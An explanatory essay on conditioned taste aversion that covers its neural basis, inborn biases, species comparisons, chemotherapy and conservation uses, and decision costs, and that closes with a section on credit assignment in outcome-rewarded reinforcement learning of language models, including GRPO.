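Rats can still learn after this trace has faded, though less well. The experimenters propose that a second, weaker trace lasts for up to eight hours and needs the first to start. They suggest it involves other parts of the brain, perhaps including the hippocampus, but did not identify it. Even the early injections never completely eliminated the aversion.

Blocking CaMKII did not stop rats from becoming used to saccharin when no illness followed. The brain can therefore record that a taste is familiar without the trace that links it to illness. The same study supports the idea that rats accept a new taste gradually, because rats given a choice 5 or 8 hours after first tasting saccharin avoided it less than rats given the choice after one hour.

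Traces of this kind might also explain how rats could keep a taste trace for hours and yet link one taste to another only if the two come within seconds. If the neurons stay quiet but ready to respond to malaise, nausea can reactivate them, while a second taste may not. This is speculative, and it depends on the mark making neurons more sensitive to malaise signals in particular. If it made them more excitable in general, a second taste might reactivate them too.

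The insular cortex also changes after the aversion has formed. In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) taught mice to avoid salt. The pattern of responses to salt across the whole population of neurons changed, but about as many neurons responded as before, and just as strongly. How this change relates to reactivation in the amygdala is unknown.

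### Do other foods and outcomes use the same circuit?

Most of these experiments used drinks, but in *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave hungry male mice a solid high-fat food for 30 minutes, then lithium immediately afterwards. Silencing the median raphe region, in the midbrain, prevented an aversion to the food, while silencing three other candidate regions did not. Activating excitatory neurons in the median raphe while the mice ate produced an aversion without lithium.

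Zhan and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion that these neurons act as a "temporal bridge" between food and malaise. Activating the neurons 30 minutes before or after the meal had no effect, whereas CGRP stimulation produced an aversion after a similar wait. Mice also avoided places where the experimenters activated the median raphe neurons, so the activation was probably unpleasant in itself and, during a meal, could put a mouse off the food without bridging any delay. The region does appear to be necessary for the aversion. Its connection to the lateral habenula was needed for the mice to show the aversion the next day but not to learn it.

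Learning about nutritious food may work differently. In pilot experiments for *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, mice came to prefer a flavour only when it overlapped in time with nutrients delivered straight into the stomach. Garcia's vitamin-deficient rats did learn across a half-hour delay, so animals can sometimes learn from a delayed benefit, perhaps because recovering from a deficiency resembles recovering from an illness. Still, the pilot result is a reason to doubt that reactivation bridges long delays for every effect of food.

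The circuit may also differ in people. According to The Transmitter, some primate studies suggest that malaise signals pass through the thalamus and insular cortex before they reach the amygdala.

The circuit also does not yet explain why animals associate illness with tastes, and shock with lights and sounds. *Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (Campos, Bowen and colleagues, 2018) found that most CGRP neurons respond to shock, heat and itch as well as to trouble in the gut. If any activity in these neurons could reactivate the brain's representation of a recent flavour, rats should readily learn to avoid tastes that are followed by shock, but they do not.

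Shock rarely makes animals avoid a taste, perhaps because a brief shock doesn't activate the CGRP neurons for long enough. When Chen stimulated these neurons five times a second, two hours produced an aversion but half an hour did not. At thirty times a second, half an hour was enough. A difference in duration would not explain why illness rarely makes animals avoid a light. To explain that, researchers would need to know whether a new light or sound also leaves central amygdala neurons ready to respond to malaise, but Zimmerman and colleagues used only flavours as cues.

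## Is the bias inborn, and in what sense is it a prior?

T. J. Testa argued in 1974 that adult rats could have learned from ordinary life to blame tastes for illness. As Domjan explains the argument, every meal gives a rat a taste and then sensations in its gut, while the things it sees and hears tend to go with other events outside its body. By adulthood, it has probably experienced a stronger correlation between tastes and illness than between tastes and pain in the skin. Garcia's rats would then have learned their bias before the experiments rather than been born with it.

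One way to test whether the bias is inborn would be to raise rats where any kind of cue could come before any kind of outcome, but this is hard to arrange. In 1980, Domjan and his colleagues instead tested five-day-old rat pups, which were too young to have learned much. Pups' eyes and ears are still closed at that age, so the experimenters could not use lights or sounds as cues. Instead, they placed smooth cardboard under the pups' bodies as a touch cue and ran saccharin solution into their mouths as a taste cue. They gave some pups lithium to make them ill and others a shock to the skin. They then measured how much saccharin each pup would swallow, or placed the pup in the middle of a chamber with cardboard on one side and terrycloth on the other and timed how long it stayed on each side. Illness produced an aversion to the saccharin but not to the cardboard, and shock did the opposite.

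Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found much the same in one-day-old pups. Testa's explanation would therefore require the pups to have learned the bias before birth. A fetus swallows fluid and so may taste things, but to learn the bias it would also need to experience tastes followed by sickness and touches followed by pain. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible.

That seems right for the two links the pups showed, taste with illness and touch with pain. Rats may also be born ready to connect lights and sounds with pain, but nobody can test this in pups that cannot yet see or hear. Experience could also strengthen or weaken an inborn bias later.

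### Selectivity without long delays

Gemberling and Domjan also varied the delay, injecting separate groups of one-day-old pups with lithium immediately after the saccharin, 30 minutes later or 90 minutes later. Only the immediate injection produced an aversion. With texture and shock, the pups learned only if the shock came while they were still on the cardboard. A shock immediately after they left it, or a minute later, had no effect.

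So an animal can have the bias without being able to learn over long delays. According to the theory of concurrent interference, selective association makes such learning possible. A pup that connects illness with tastes but not textures should therefore have few rival cues after half an hour, yet it fails to learn the association. Milk could have been a rival taste if the pups had any during the wait, but the simpler conclusion is that selectivity is not enough and something else has to keep the taste available.

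That something may be a general ability to hold information for a while. With Abram Amsel's laboratory, Domjan traced how long-delay learning develops in young rats and found that it followed the same course as other forms of working memory. If the ability is general, adult rats learn over long delays partly by using a capacity that also serves other kinds of learning.

Gallistel's theory offers another explanation, that a delay matters only relative to the usual time between illnesses. A one-day-old pup has lived for about 24 hours, which is only 48 times a 30-minute delay and 16 times a 90-minute one. Both ratios are well below the low hundreds that typical animals need to learn from one experience. If nausea begins five minutes after an immediate injection, the ratio is 288, which should be just enough. The theory fits well, but the five minutes is a guess and memory also improves with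 age, so the pups' failure does not favour one explanation over the other.

### Do animals that eat differently learn differently?

If natural selection produced the bias, its form should depend on how a species finds food and what poisons it risks. Quail are the best-known example. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral (1971), in *Illness-induced aversions in rat and quail*, gave sour, dark blue water to rats and bobwhite quail and made them ill half an hour later. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, and the blue more strongly.

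Quail pick out seeds by sight, so colour may be more useful to them than taste for judging what they are about to swallow. But the quail that blamed blue water were blaming something they drank, so the experiment does not show that they would blame a blue light in the room. At a more general level, the two species may share a bias towards whatever features each uses to recognize food.

Paul Rozin suggested in 1976 that rats learn aversions so well because they eat almost anything, and that animals with a narrow diet might be worse at it. *Food aversion learning in kangaroo rats* (Daly, Rauschenberger and Behrends, 1982) compared two closely related desert rodents in California. Merriam's kangaroo rat eats the seeds of many plants and some greens, while the chisel-toothed kangaroo rat of the Owens Valley lives almost entirely on the salty leaves of a few shrubs. Kangaroo rats rarely drink,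 so the experimenters used solid food, usually sunflower seeds, which were new to the animals.

In the first experiment, four of five poisoned generalists later ate almost no sunflower seeds when they could choose wheat, while all five of their controls ate some. None of the five poisoned specialists avoided the seeds. Rozin had predicted this result. But when the experiment was repeated, 22 animals that had eaten a more varied laboratory diet showed neither a reliable aversion nor a difference between the species. In a third experiment, the generalists learned after one poisoning and the specialists after two. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two species also differed in how much they initially liked the foods, and perhaps in how lithium affected them.

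Daly and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the animals approached unfamiliar food. They offered barley and two kinds of lentil, all new to the animals, and checked every hour what each one had eaten. In the first hour in which they ate any, nine of 13 generalists tried only one of the foods and none tried all three. Four of 13 specialists tried only one, and five tried all three. An animal that tries new foods one at a time can much more easily tell which one made it ill, whatever its learning rules are. Natural selection can therefore improve credit assignment by changing what an animal does before the outcome as well as how it learns afterwards.

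The vampire bat is a more extreme specialist, since it eats only blood. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003) compared it with one insect-eating and two fruit-eating bat species. Milius reports in *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch* that the other three species ate food flavoured with cinnamon, while the vampires drank cow blood containing citric acid, which earlier tests had shown they could detect. An injection then made the bats sick, either at once or an hour later. At the next meal, the insect and fruit eaters barely touched the flavoured food, whatever the delay, but the vampires showed no significant aversion.

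Ratcliffe and colleagues take this as support for taste aversions being an adaptive specialization. Blood from a living animal is unlikely to be poisonous, so a vampire bat gains little from learning taste aversions. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior*, a later study of young vampire bats, describes the species as having lost the ability. That is a reasonable inference, since three other bat species and many other mammals have it.

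The vampire bats may have failed for other reasons. They were given a different flavour from the other bats, and may have noticed it without finding it distinctive. Akst, in *Vampire Bats Lack Bitter Taste*, reports that the species has largely lost the ability to taste bitterness, so taste in general may matter less to it. Vampire bats also eat only blood and can starve after two or three nights without it, so they may drink blood they have learned to distrust. They are also only one species, and comparing them with other animals with narrow diets would show whether diet is the reason.

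Not all generalists can link a taste to illness that comes hours later. Lyu and Mizunami (2022), in *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus*, tested an insect that, like the rat, eats many things. Crickets that drank sugar solution 5 to 10 minutes before a lithium injection drank less of it the next day. Those that drank it one or eight hours before the injection, or after it, did not. The effect was modest, and they compared each group only with its own earlier drinking because individual crickets varied so much. Still, the same species has trouble connecting a smell with water across a gap of 20 seconds, so crickets can connect a taste with illness across a gap at least 15 times as long.

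Lyu and Mizunami describe similarly short limits in other invertebrates. Locusts learned to avoid a food's smell when a toxin followed after 30 minutes but not after an hour, and pond snails learned with gaps of 10 seconds to 3 minutes. Small animals have short, simple guts, so a poison may make them ill sooner, and the ability to learn over long delays would then be of little use to them. But nobody has yet measured how soon a poisoned meal makes a cricket feel ill. The cricket experiment used no lights or sounds, so its results concern delay, not selectivity.

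### Can a bias evolve in the laboratory?

A weakness of species comparisons is that any two species differ in many ways, so a researcher can usually find a difference that fits the result. Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news service, that earlier explanations of such biases had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". She and David Stephens tried to produce a bias by controlling evolution themselves.

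In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), Dunlap and Stephens exposed populations of fruit flies to quinine, a bitter chemical, together with colours and odours. They varied how reliable each cue was. In some populations, the odour paired with quinine was a good guide to where the flies should lay their eggs and the colour was a poor one, while in others the reverse was true. The experimenters chose which eggs would produce the next generation, so flies that learned from the reliable cue and ignored the unreliable one had more descendants.

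After 40 generations in which odour was reliable and colour was not, flies had become better at connecting quinine with odour and worse at connecting it with colour. More generally, learning had changed in line with how reliable each cue had been in the population's past. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without experience, cites the study to support the view that reliable associations in a species' history shape what it can learn.

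The experiment is persuasive because the experimenters decided in advance which cue would be reliable, and a natural preference for odour cannot explain why the flies' preference depended on the treatment. The result shows that natural selection can change which associations animals learn easily, and can do so quickly. It does not prove that rats acquired their bias in the same way, and because quinine tastes bad immediately, the experiment did not test learning about delayed illness.

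### Special adaptation or general law?

Learning researchers had argued for decades about what such a bias means for their theories. In a 1970 review, Martin Seligman proposed that evolution leaves animals *prepared* to connect some events, *unprepared* for others and *contraprepared* for still others, which they connect only with great difficulty or not at all. He suggested that the laws of learning might differ along this scale. Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that poison avoidance was an "adaptive specialization", a form of learning shaped by one problem in the animal's life.

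Ten years later, Seligman (1980) listed in *This Week's Citation Classic* how his aversion to béarnaise sauce had broken the usual assumptions about learning. Besides the delay and the selectivity, the aversion had lasted 13 years and had persisted after he found out that stomach flu was going around. It also made evolutionary sense, which he counted as another departure because learning to pair arbitrary events did not. *Classical Conditioning*, a later review, adds that the sauce itself had come to taste bad, as flavours seem to for rats that have been ill, which suggests a different process from ordinary predictive learning.

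The other side held that taste aversions follow the usual laws of learning, but with unusual parameter values. Alexandra Logue reviewed the evidence in 1979 and concluded that they differ from other learning mostly in degree. Overshadowing and latent inhibition, for example, occur with tastes as they do with lights and sounds. According to the *Chapter 6 Summary* of a learning textbook from Oxford University Press, researchers later found many of the supposedly unique properties in other kinds of conditioning and explained them with a growing set of general principles. According to the same summary, though, some cues go with some consequences better than others, and evolution strongly influences learning.

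Domjan draws on both views. He thinks a general theory could treat long-delay learning as an exception, but that selective association is much harder to set aside, because the same cue can work well or badly depending on what follows it. But his own experiments used the standard methods of the general tradition, and he links the limited delays over which pups can learn to the development of ordinary working memory.

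Damianopoulos objected to the logic of the whole argument for biological constraints. He considered four kinds of evidence, including one-trial learning and the crossover between cues and outcomes, and found none of them compelling. His main objection was that researchers treated a failure to learn as both a refutation of the general laws of learning and proof of a biological constraint, without having identified what caused the failure. An animal can fail to learn for many reasons, so this is a fair criticism of much of the early work, including the vampire bat evidence. It applies less to the fly evidence, because Dunlap and Stephens manipulated the proposed cause and the learning changed as predicted.

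Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a different law of learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats prepared learning as one mechanism whose settings evolution has adjusted for different kinds of information. On this view, one can call learning general because the mechanism is shared, or specialized because the settings differ. But a general law whose settings depend on the combination of cue and outcome is already incompatible with the old principle that any cue works as well as any other. Seligman had hoped his review would lead researchers to look for differences between species and their ways of life. He considered the review a failure because they mostly kept looking for similarities, which may be why good comparisons are still so few.

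### A formula for blame

Probability theory gives the word "prior" a more exact meaning. Suppose an animal falls ill and exactly one of the events it remembers was the cause. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular event was responsible is

probability of a cause, given the illness = (its weight × its fit) ÷ (the sum of weight × fit for every candidate event)

The *weight* is the prior. It measures how likely events of that kind are to cause illness, before the animal considers anything about this case. The *fit*, which statisticians call the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if that event were the cause. The evidence includes the kind of illness and when it began.

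Suppose a rat falls ill after an afternoon in which it had one new taste and noticed 300 other things, such as noises, lights and movements. If all 301 have the same prior weight and fit the evidence equally well, the taste gets 1/301 of the blame, or 0.3%. If the taste has 1,000 times the prior weight of each other event, it gets 1,000/1,300, or 77%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the prior matters when the rat has only one illness to learn from. Each row below changes one thing about the second case.

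| Situation | Calculation | Share for the new taste |
|---|---|---|
| All events have equal weight | 1 ÷ 301 | 0.3% |
| The taste has a weight of 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,300 | 77% |
| The same, with 100 more sights and sounds | 1,000 ÷ 1,400 | 71% |
| The same, with a second new taste | 1,000 ÷ 2,300 | 43% |
| The same, but every other event fits ten times better | 1,000 ÷ 4,000 | 25% |

One rival taste reduces the blame on a food far more than a hundred extra sights and sounds do, roughly as Revusky proposed about interference. The last row shows the limit of the bias. If the animal expects causes to act quickly, other events that came just before the nausea fit better, and this can outweigh even a strong prior.

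A rat without the bias could still find the cause by falling ill repeatedly. Suppose the same taste comes before every illness, and each of the other events has a one in ten chance of preceding any given illness. Of the 300, about 30 would still be possible causes after the second illness, about 3 after the third, and usually none after the fourth. In this example, a rat with the prior needs about three fewer poisonings to find the cause.

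The weights must also depend on the outcome. A rat that gave tastes a high weight for every outcome would blame saccharin for a shock, and rats usually don't. The animal needs something like a table of weights, with kinds of cue along one side and kinds of outcome along the other. The pups seem to be born with at least part of such a table, and the quail's differs from the rat's.

### Does a rat calculate anything?

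An animal could link illness to a taste from several hours earlier for any of three reasons. It might have a prior over causes, meaning the weights in the formula. It might have a prior over delays, meaning an expectation of how long each kind of cause takes to act, which would enter through the fit. Or it might learn faster about tastes and illness than about other combinations, without representing causes or probabilities.

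The newborn pups are good evidence that the bias about causes is separate from the tolerance of delay, since they have the first and mostly lack the second. Rats also seem to tolerate a delay without expecting one. If a rat expected poisons to take about an hour, it should blame a taste from an hour ago more than one from a few minutes ago. The rats in the Sydney experiments did the reverse, blaming the sour drink more when it came just before the illness. This suggests that rats blame recent tastes most, and that the blame declines slowly as the delay grows. No experiment with rats has clearly shown that learning is best at some delay matched to digestion, though the insects' shorter limits suggest that evolution may have adjusted how long a delay animals can tolerate.

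A prior over causes is harder to distinguish from a difference in learning rate, because after one illness both predict a strong aversion to the taste and a weak one to the sound. Their predictions differ once there is more evidence. Larsen and Hyde's experiment allows a rough comparison, because a clicker sounded on exactly the ten days out of 20 when the rats became ill. Ten days can be chosen from 20 in 184,756 ways, so an exact match had only about one chance in 185,000 of occurring by coincidence. An ideal reasoner who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the clicks being the cause would have ended with odds of about 185 to 1 in favour.

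If the rats used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.4 for tastes and a thousandth of that for clicks, the clicks would have reached a strength of 0.004 after ten illnesses, far too small to notice. The rats showed no sign of learning about the clicks, as the learning-rate account predicts. They might have blamed the injections instead, but the rats for which taste was the signal had the same injections and still learned to avoid the taste. A reasoner with a prior of many millions to one against clicks would also have ignored them, so the result rules out only a moderate prior.

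The formula can also be tested by teaching an animal that one taste is harmless. The shares must add up to 100%, so if one of two new tastes turns out to be harmless, the other's share should rise from 43% back to 77%. Yet when Kwok and Boakes removed their rats' aversion to the sour drink, the aversion to sucrose did not grow. Perhaps the rats concluded only that the sour drink was safe now, not that it had been safe before. But a simple learning rate explains the result without that assumption, because under such a rule the aversion to sucrose does not change when the rat drinks something else.

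Seligman's aversion likewise persisted after he learned about the flu. Rats and people seem to have a prior in the loose sense of a bias that precedes the evidence, and rats have it within a day of birth. There is much less reason to think that they update it with later evidence according to Bayes' rule. Natural selection over many generations may have taken the place of that calculation, leaving each animal with little more than a fast learning rate for the combinations that had usually been right.

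## When does the bias blame the wrong food?

A fast learning rate for food and illness produces a mistaken aversion whenever something other than food caused the illness, as happened with Seligman's béarnaise sauce. Bernstein (1994) writes in *Development of food aversions during illness* that such aversions "seem to defy cognition", because people form them while knowing that the food did not make them ill.

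Knowing that a food is harmless may not remove an aversion to it, because nausea changes how the food tastes. Bernstein describes a 1982 survey in which Pelchat and Rozin questioned people who avoided foods they were allergic to. Those whose allergy caused nausea said they disliked the taste. Those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food just as carefully but still liked it. A person can therefore find a food revolting even while knowing it is harmless. Learning about the flu corrected Seligman's belief about the sauce but did not remove his aversion, which did not depend on that belief.

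Rats can form an aversion even when they are under anaesthetic for the whole illness. Lin and colleagues conclude that the learning is "blind to the origin" of the illness and links it to an earlier taste. They suggest this would be useful if a poisonous food put an animal into a coma. An animal that learned nothing might wake up hungry and eat a lethal amount of the same food.

### Ice cream before chemotherapy

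Chemotherapy is a cleaner test than flu because the drugs are known to cause the nausea. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein published an experiment in *Science* with 41 children receiving cancer treatment. Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, calls it the first to establish a taste aversion in people by controlling both the taste and the illness.

Some of the children ate Mapletoff, an ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, 15 to 60 minutes before receiving drugs that upset the gut. Others received such drugs but played with a toy beforehand. A third group ate Mapletoff and then had either a drug that does not upset the gut or no drug at all. Two to four weeks later, the children could choose Mapletoff or time with a toy. Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food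 hedonics*, give the results:

| Before treatment | Treatment | Chose Mapletoff later |
|---|---|---|
| Mapletoff | Drugs that upset the gut | 21% |
| Toy | Drugs that upset the gut | 67% |
| Mapletoff | Gentler drug or none | 73% |

Neither the drugs alone nor the ice cream alone put most children off Mapletoff. Months later, Bernstein offered the children Mapletoff and another odd flavour, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before becoming ill ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but they avoided the Mapletoff.

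Curtis and colleagues gave the study their lowest quality rating because of its patient selection, lack of blinding and statistics. The study was also small, since 21% of one group can only have been about three children. But the difference was large, and Bernstein found much the same in adults two years later.

Mapletoff was an ideal target because it was new. A second study, from 1982, looked at ordinary foods that children had eaten four to five hours before treatment. A week later, 62.5% of those given gut-upsetting drugs had developed aversions, compared with 35.4% of the controls. The high control figure suggests that the questionnaire also picked up ordinary changes in what children say they like, so the drugs may account for only the difference, about 27 percentage points.

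The problem continues with modern drugs, though it may be less common. Suka, Katsube and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, surveyed 243 outpatients at a Tokyo hospital and found that 23% came to avoid particular foods, most often rice or bread, meat and greasy food. Earlier studies reported 21% to 62%. Patients with aversions lost 0.9 kg on average, while the others' weight hardly changed. The aversions may not have caused that loss, because patients who received more cell-killing drugs were also more likely to develop aversions. The questionnaire may also have counted some foods that patients disliked because the drugs had changed their sense of taste.

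### Tumours and loss of appetite

An illness that develops slowly has no clear start, so no meal stands out as coming just before it. Bernstein nevertheless suspected that aversions contribute to the loss of appetite that some tumours cause. In 1980 Bernstein and Sigmundi gave a new diet to rats with implanted tumours and to healthy rats. After ten days the rats with tumours were eating much less than the healthy ones. When the rats with tumours could choose a different food, they strongly rejected the new diet, and their total intake nearly doubled. Much of their apparent general loss of appetite was therefore an aversion to that diet.

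Later experiments supported this explanation. Rats with tumours lost less weight if they ate their familiar laboratory food, and they ate more if the experimenters changed the diet every three days. Like a tumour, a steady eight-day infusion of lithium sharply reduced how much rats ate of a new diet but not of a familiar one.

It is less clear how much this matters for people, who can usually eat something else. Bernstein thought fussy eaters would be most at risk, because they have few alternatives, but said the importance of aversions in patients' loss of appetite "remains an empirical question".

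### Giving the blame a harmless target

If a new taste attracts the blame for illness, a hospital can supply one to protect a patient's usual foods. In 1987 Broberg and Bernstein gave children coconut and root beer sweets between a meal and their chemotherapy. Geiger and Wolfgram (2013) report in *Overshadowing as prevention of anticipatory nausea and vomiting in pediatric cancer patients* that these children were twice as likely to eat some of a later test meal. The sweets acted as a *scapegoat* by overshadowing the meal. They had a strong, unusual taste and came closer to the illness than the meal did, and the rat experiments had found that a competing taste interferes most when it comes late. The child still blames the wrong food, but it is one the child can easily do without.

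*Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment* (Mattes, 1994) reports a larger test with 209 patients, some of whom had a fruit drink, halva or an odour as a scapegoat before their first treatments. Patients who came to dislike the scapegoat formed 30% fewer aversions to their normal foods than the other patients did. The drink worked best, probably because patients consumed more of it.

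The benefit of offering everyone a scapegoat food is probably less than 30%, because that figure leaves out patients who tried one and did not come to dislike it. However, the patients who did come to dislike it had fewer aversions to their normal foods. People who form aversions easily should have more aversions of every kind, so this makes it more believable that the scapegoat protected them.

Hospitals have also tried scapegoats against nausea that starts before treatment. According to Geiger and Wolfgram, 25 to 30% of chemotherapy patients start to feel sick before the infusion, when they see or smell the clinic. So despite the bias towards food, people can link places with nausea when the illness is severe and keeps returning.

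In one study of 16 adults, none of the eight who had strongly flavoured drinks before treatment developed this early nausea, compared with two of the eight who had water. In a pilot study of 30 children, none of the 15 who had a scapegoat developed it, compared with 13 of the other 15. Geiger and Wolfgram warn that recruitment problems may have exaggerated the second result, and they designed a trial with 52 children to test the method properly.

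### Teaching predators to avoid toxic toads

Conservationists and farmers have used taste aversions to change what wild animals eat. The online textbook Psych Web describes a 1976 study in which coyotes ate mutton laced with lithium and then left sheep alone, and a 1983 study that stopped crows from eating eggs.

The most ambitious attempts to teach predators to avoid a food involve cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935 to control pests. The toads are so poisonous that most native predators die within minutes of trying to eat one. A predator that dies from its first toad can't learn to avoid them, so conservationists try to give it a milder first experience.

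Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, tested this training on freshwater crocodiles at four sites in north-western Australia. They removed the most poisonous parts of dead toads, injected the legs with lithium chloride and hung the carcasses just above the water. They put out 2,395 baits. Crocodiles ate 92% of the toads on the first night and about half on the third, fourth and fifth.

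The researchers also hung up pieces of chicken on the first and last nights to check that the crocodiles were not simply full. At one crowded, isolated site, the crocodiles ate 96% of the toads and 92% of the chicken on the first night. On the fifth and last night, they ate 26% of the toads and 76% of the chicken.

Ward-Fear and colleagues compared deaths at Danggu, where toads had arrived before the baiting in late 2021, with deaths at Roundwater, a nearby site without baits. The figures are percentages of the estimated local population.

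| Year | Danggu | Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33% | No figure |
| 2020 | 30% | 20% |
| 2021 | 1.5% after baiting | 40% |
| 2022 | 11% | 36% |

The drop to 1.5% exaggerates the effect, because the baiting ended after most of the season in which crocodiles die from eating toads. The 2022 figure is a better measure, and it is still only about a third of the earlier level. But by then toads had already killed many of the crocodiles most inclined to eat them, which could also have reduced the deaths. Roundwater showed no such decline, but it was a single site where the researchers found only six to eight dead crocodiles a year.

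Lithium chloride is salty, so the crocodiles might have learned to avoid salty baits rather than toads. Ward-Fear and colleagues acknowledge that they should ideally have tested this with untreated toad carcasses. The fall in deaths suggests that the aversion carried over to live toads.

Training has sometimes failed to protect other species in the wild. Ward-Fear (2016) reports that captured goannas, which are large lizards, learned to avoid live toads after eating toad sausages containing lithium, but survived no better after release. Wild goannas that met live young toads, which are less poisonous than adults, did survive better. Researchers later released young toads across whole sites before the adults arrived. Goanna populations fell by up to 94% at sites without these releases, according to Scimex's *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*.

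The clearest disappointment involved northern quolls, small, endangered marsupial predators. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes baiting three populations with a nausea-inducing drug and leaving four untreated. After the toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 65% at the untreated sites and by 94% at the treated ones.

The training probably did not make toads more dangerous. The sites were not assigned at random, so the treated populations may already have been at greater risk, and the dose may have been too low. Indigo's trials also suggest that most quolls lose the aversion within 120 days, so they may have lost it before they met a toad. Crocodiles may forget too, since at a site baited two years in a row they ate many baits again at the start of the second year. Clark (2025), in *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science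 teaching quolls to avoid cane toads*, reports that rangers and ecologists are testing the method with quolls on the Kimberley coast, where the main challenge is to apply it across a vast and remote area.

### When is a mistaken aversion worth its cost?

Lin and colleagues point out that very small doses of poison can trigger taste aversion learning. This helps an animal stop eating early but also makes false alarms likely. They argue that an animal is better off staying hungry than eating poison. Whether that is true depends on how likely the food is to be poisonous and how much harm each mistake does.

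Let *p* be the probability that the food caused the illness, C the cost of giving up a safe food, and D the cost of eating a poisonous one again. Avoiding the food costs (1 − p) × C on average, and eating it again costs p × D. Avoidance is the better choice when

p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose that losing a safe food does 1 unit of harm and a second poisoning does 100. Avoiding the food is then better whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of being the cause. If the true chance is 5%, an animal that always blames the food will be wrong in 95 of 100 illnesses. Those mistakes do 95 units of harm, but the animal avoids five poisonings that would have done 500. The first row of the table shows this example as an average per illness, and each of the other rows changes one number. As before, the numbers are invented.

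| Situation | p | C | D | Cost of avoiding | Cost of eating again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many other foods | 5% | 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Hardly any other food | 5% | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Mild poison | 5% | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Chemotherapy | 0% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The bias stops being useful when other foods are scarce, when the poison is mild, or when food almost never causes the illness. Vampire bats, which eat only blood, are an extreme case of scarce alternatives. In chemotherapy, the treatment causes the sickness, so avoiding a food prevents no poisoning.

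Repeated illness makes the problem worse, because each new aversion leaves fewer foods and so makes losing the next one more harmful. If a food has a 5% chance of being poisonous and eating poison does 100 units of harm, avoiding the food is no longer worthwhile once losing a safe food would do more than about 5.3 units of harm. An animal that learned by this calculation would become more reluctant to blame its food as its diet narrowed. The rats with tumours apparently did not, since they formed a strong aversion to the only diet they had.

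The calculation also leaves out two harms of blaming the wrong food. An animal that avoids a safe food gets no further evidence about it, so the error can last for years. And a rat that eats tainted food and then something new and harmless may blame the new food and go back to the one that poisoned it.

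## How does outcome-only training spread credit over a long piece of reasoning?

A language model writes its answers one *token* (a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, which is called *pretraining*. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. One complete attempt, including all the reasoning before the answer, is called a *rollout*.

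In the simplest case, an automatic checker gives a rollout 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This *outcome reward* contains no information about the steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts rollouts at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, so one score must guide changes to about 23,000 token choices.

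The usual method is a *policy-gradient* update, where "policy" means the model's probabilities for what to write next. For every token in a rollout, the training program works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more likely in that place. It multiplies this change by the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than a baseline:

update = average over rollouts of [advantage × sum of the changes that make each token more likely]

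A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

### The same credit for every token

The baseline should reflect how well the model usually does on the problem. An older method trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate this. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, does without a critic. The model attempts each problem several times, and its attempts serve as the baseline for one another. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, give the formula:

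advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO then copies the result to every token in the rollout.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

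Suppose that one of the correct rollouts is 10,000 tokens long. Early on, the model tries a substitution that doesn't help and abandons it after 400 tokens. Much later, a 30-token step solves the problem.

| Part of the rollout | Tokens | Advantage of each token | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | 400 | +1 | +400 |
| Decisive step | 30 | +1 | +30 |
| Everything else | 9,570 | +1 | +9,570 |

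In a successful rollout, each token of the wrong turn gets the same credit as each token of the decisive step, and the wrong turn gets more in total because it is longer. If a failed rollout contains 9,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then an arithmetic error, the tokens of sound reasoning get −1 along with the error.

Even when every token gets equal credit, training has most of its effect at the points where the model could easily have written something else. This is because the push on a token's score inside the model is its advantage multiplied by one minus its probability. With an advantage of +1, a token that the model would have written 99% of the time gets a push of 0.01, while one it would have written 20% of the time gets 0.8.

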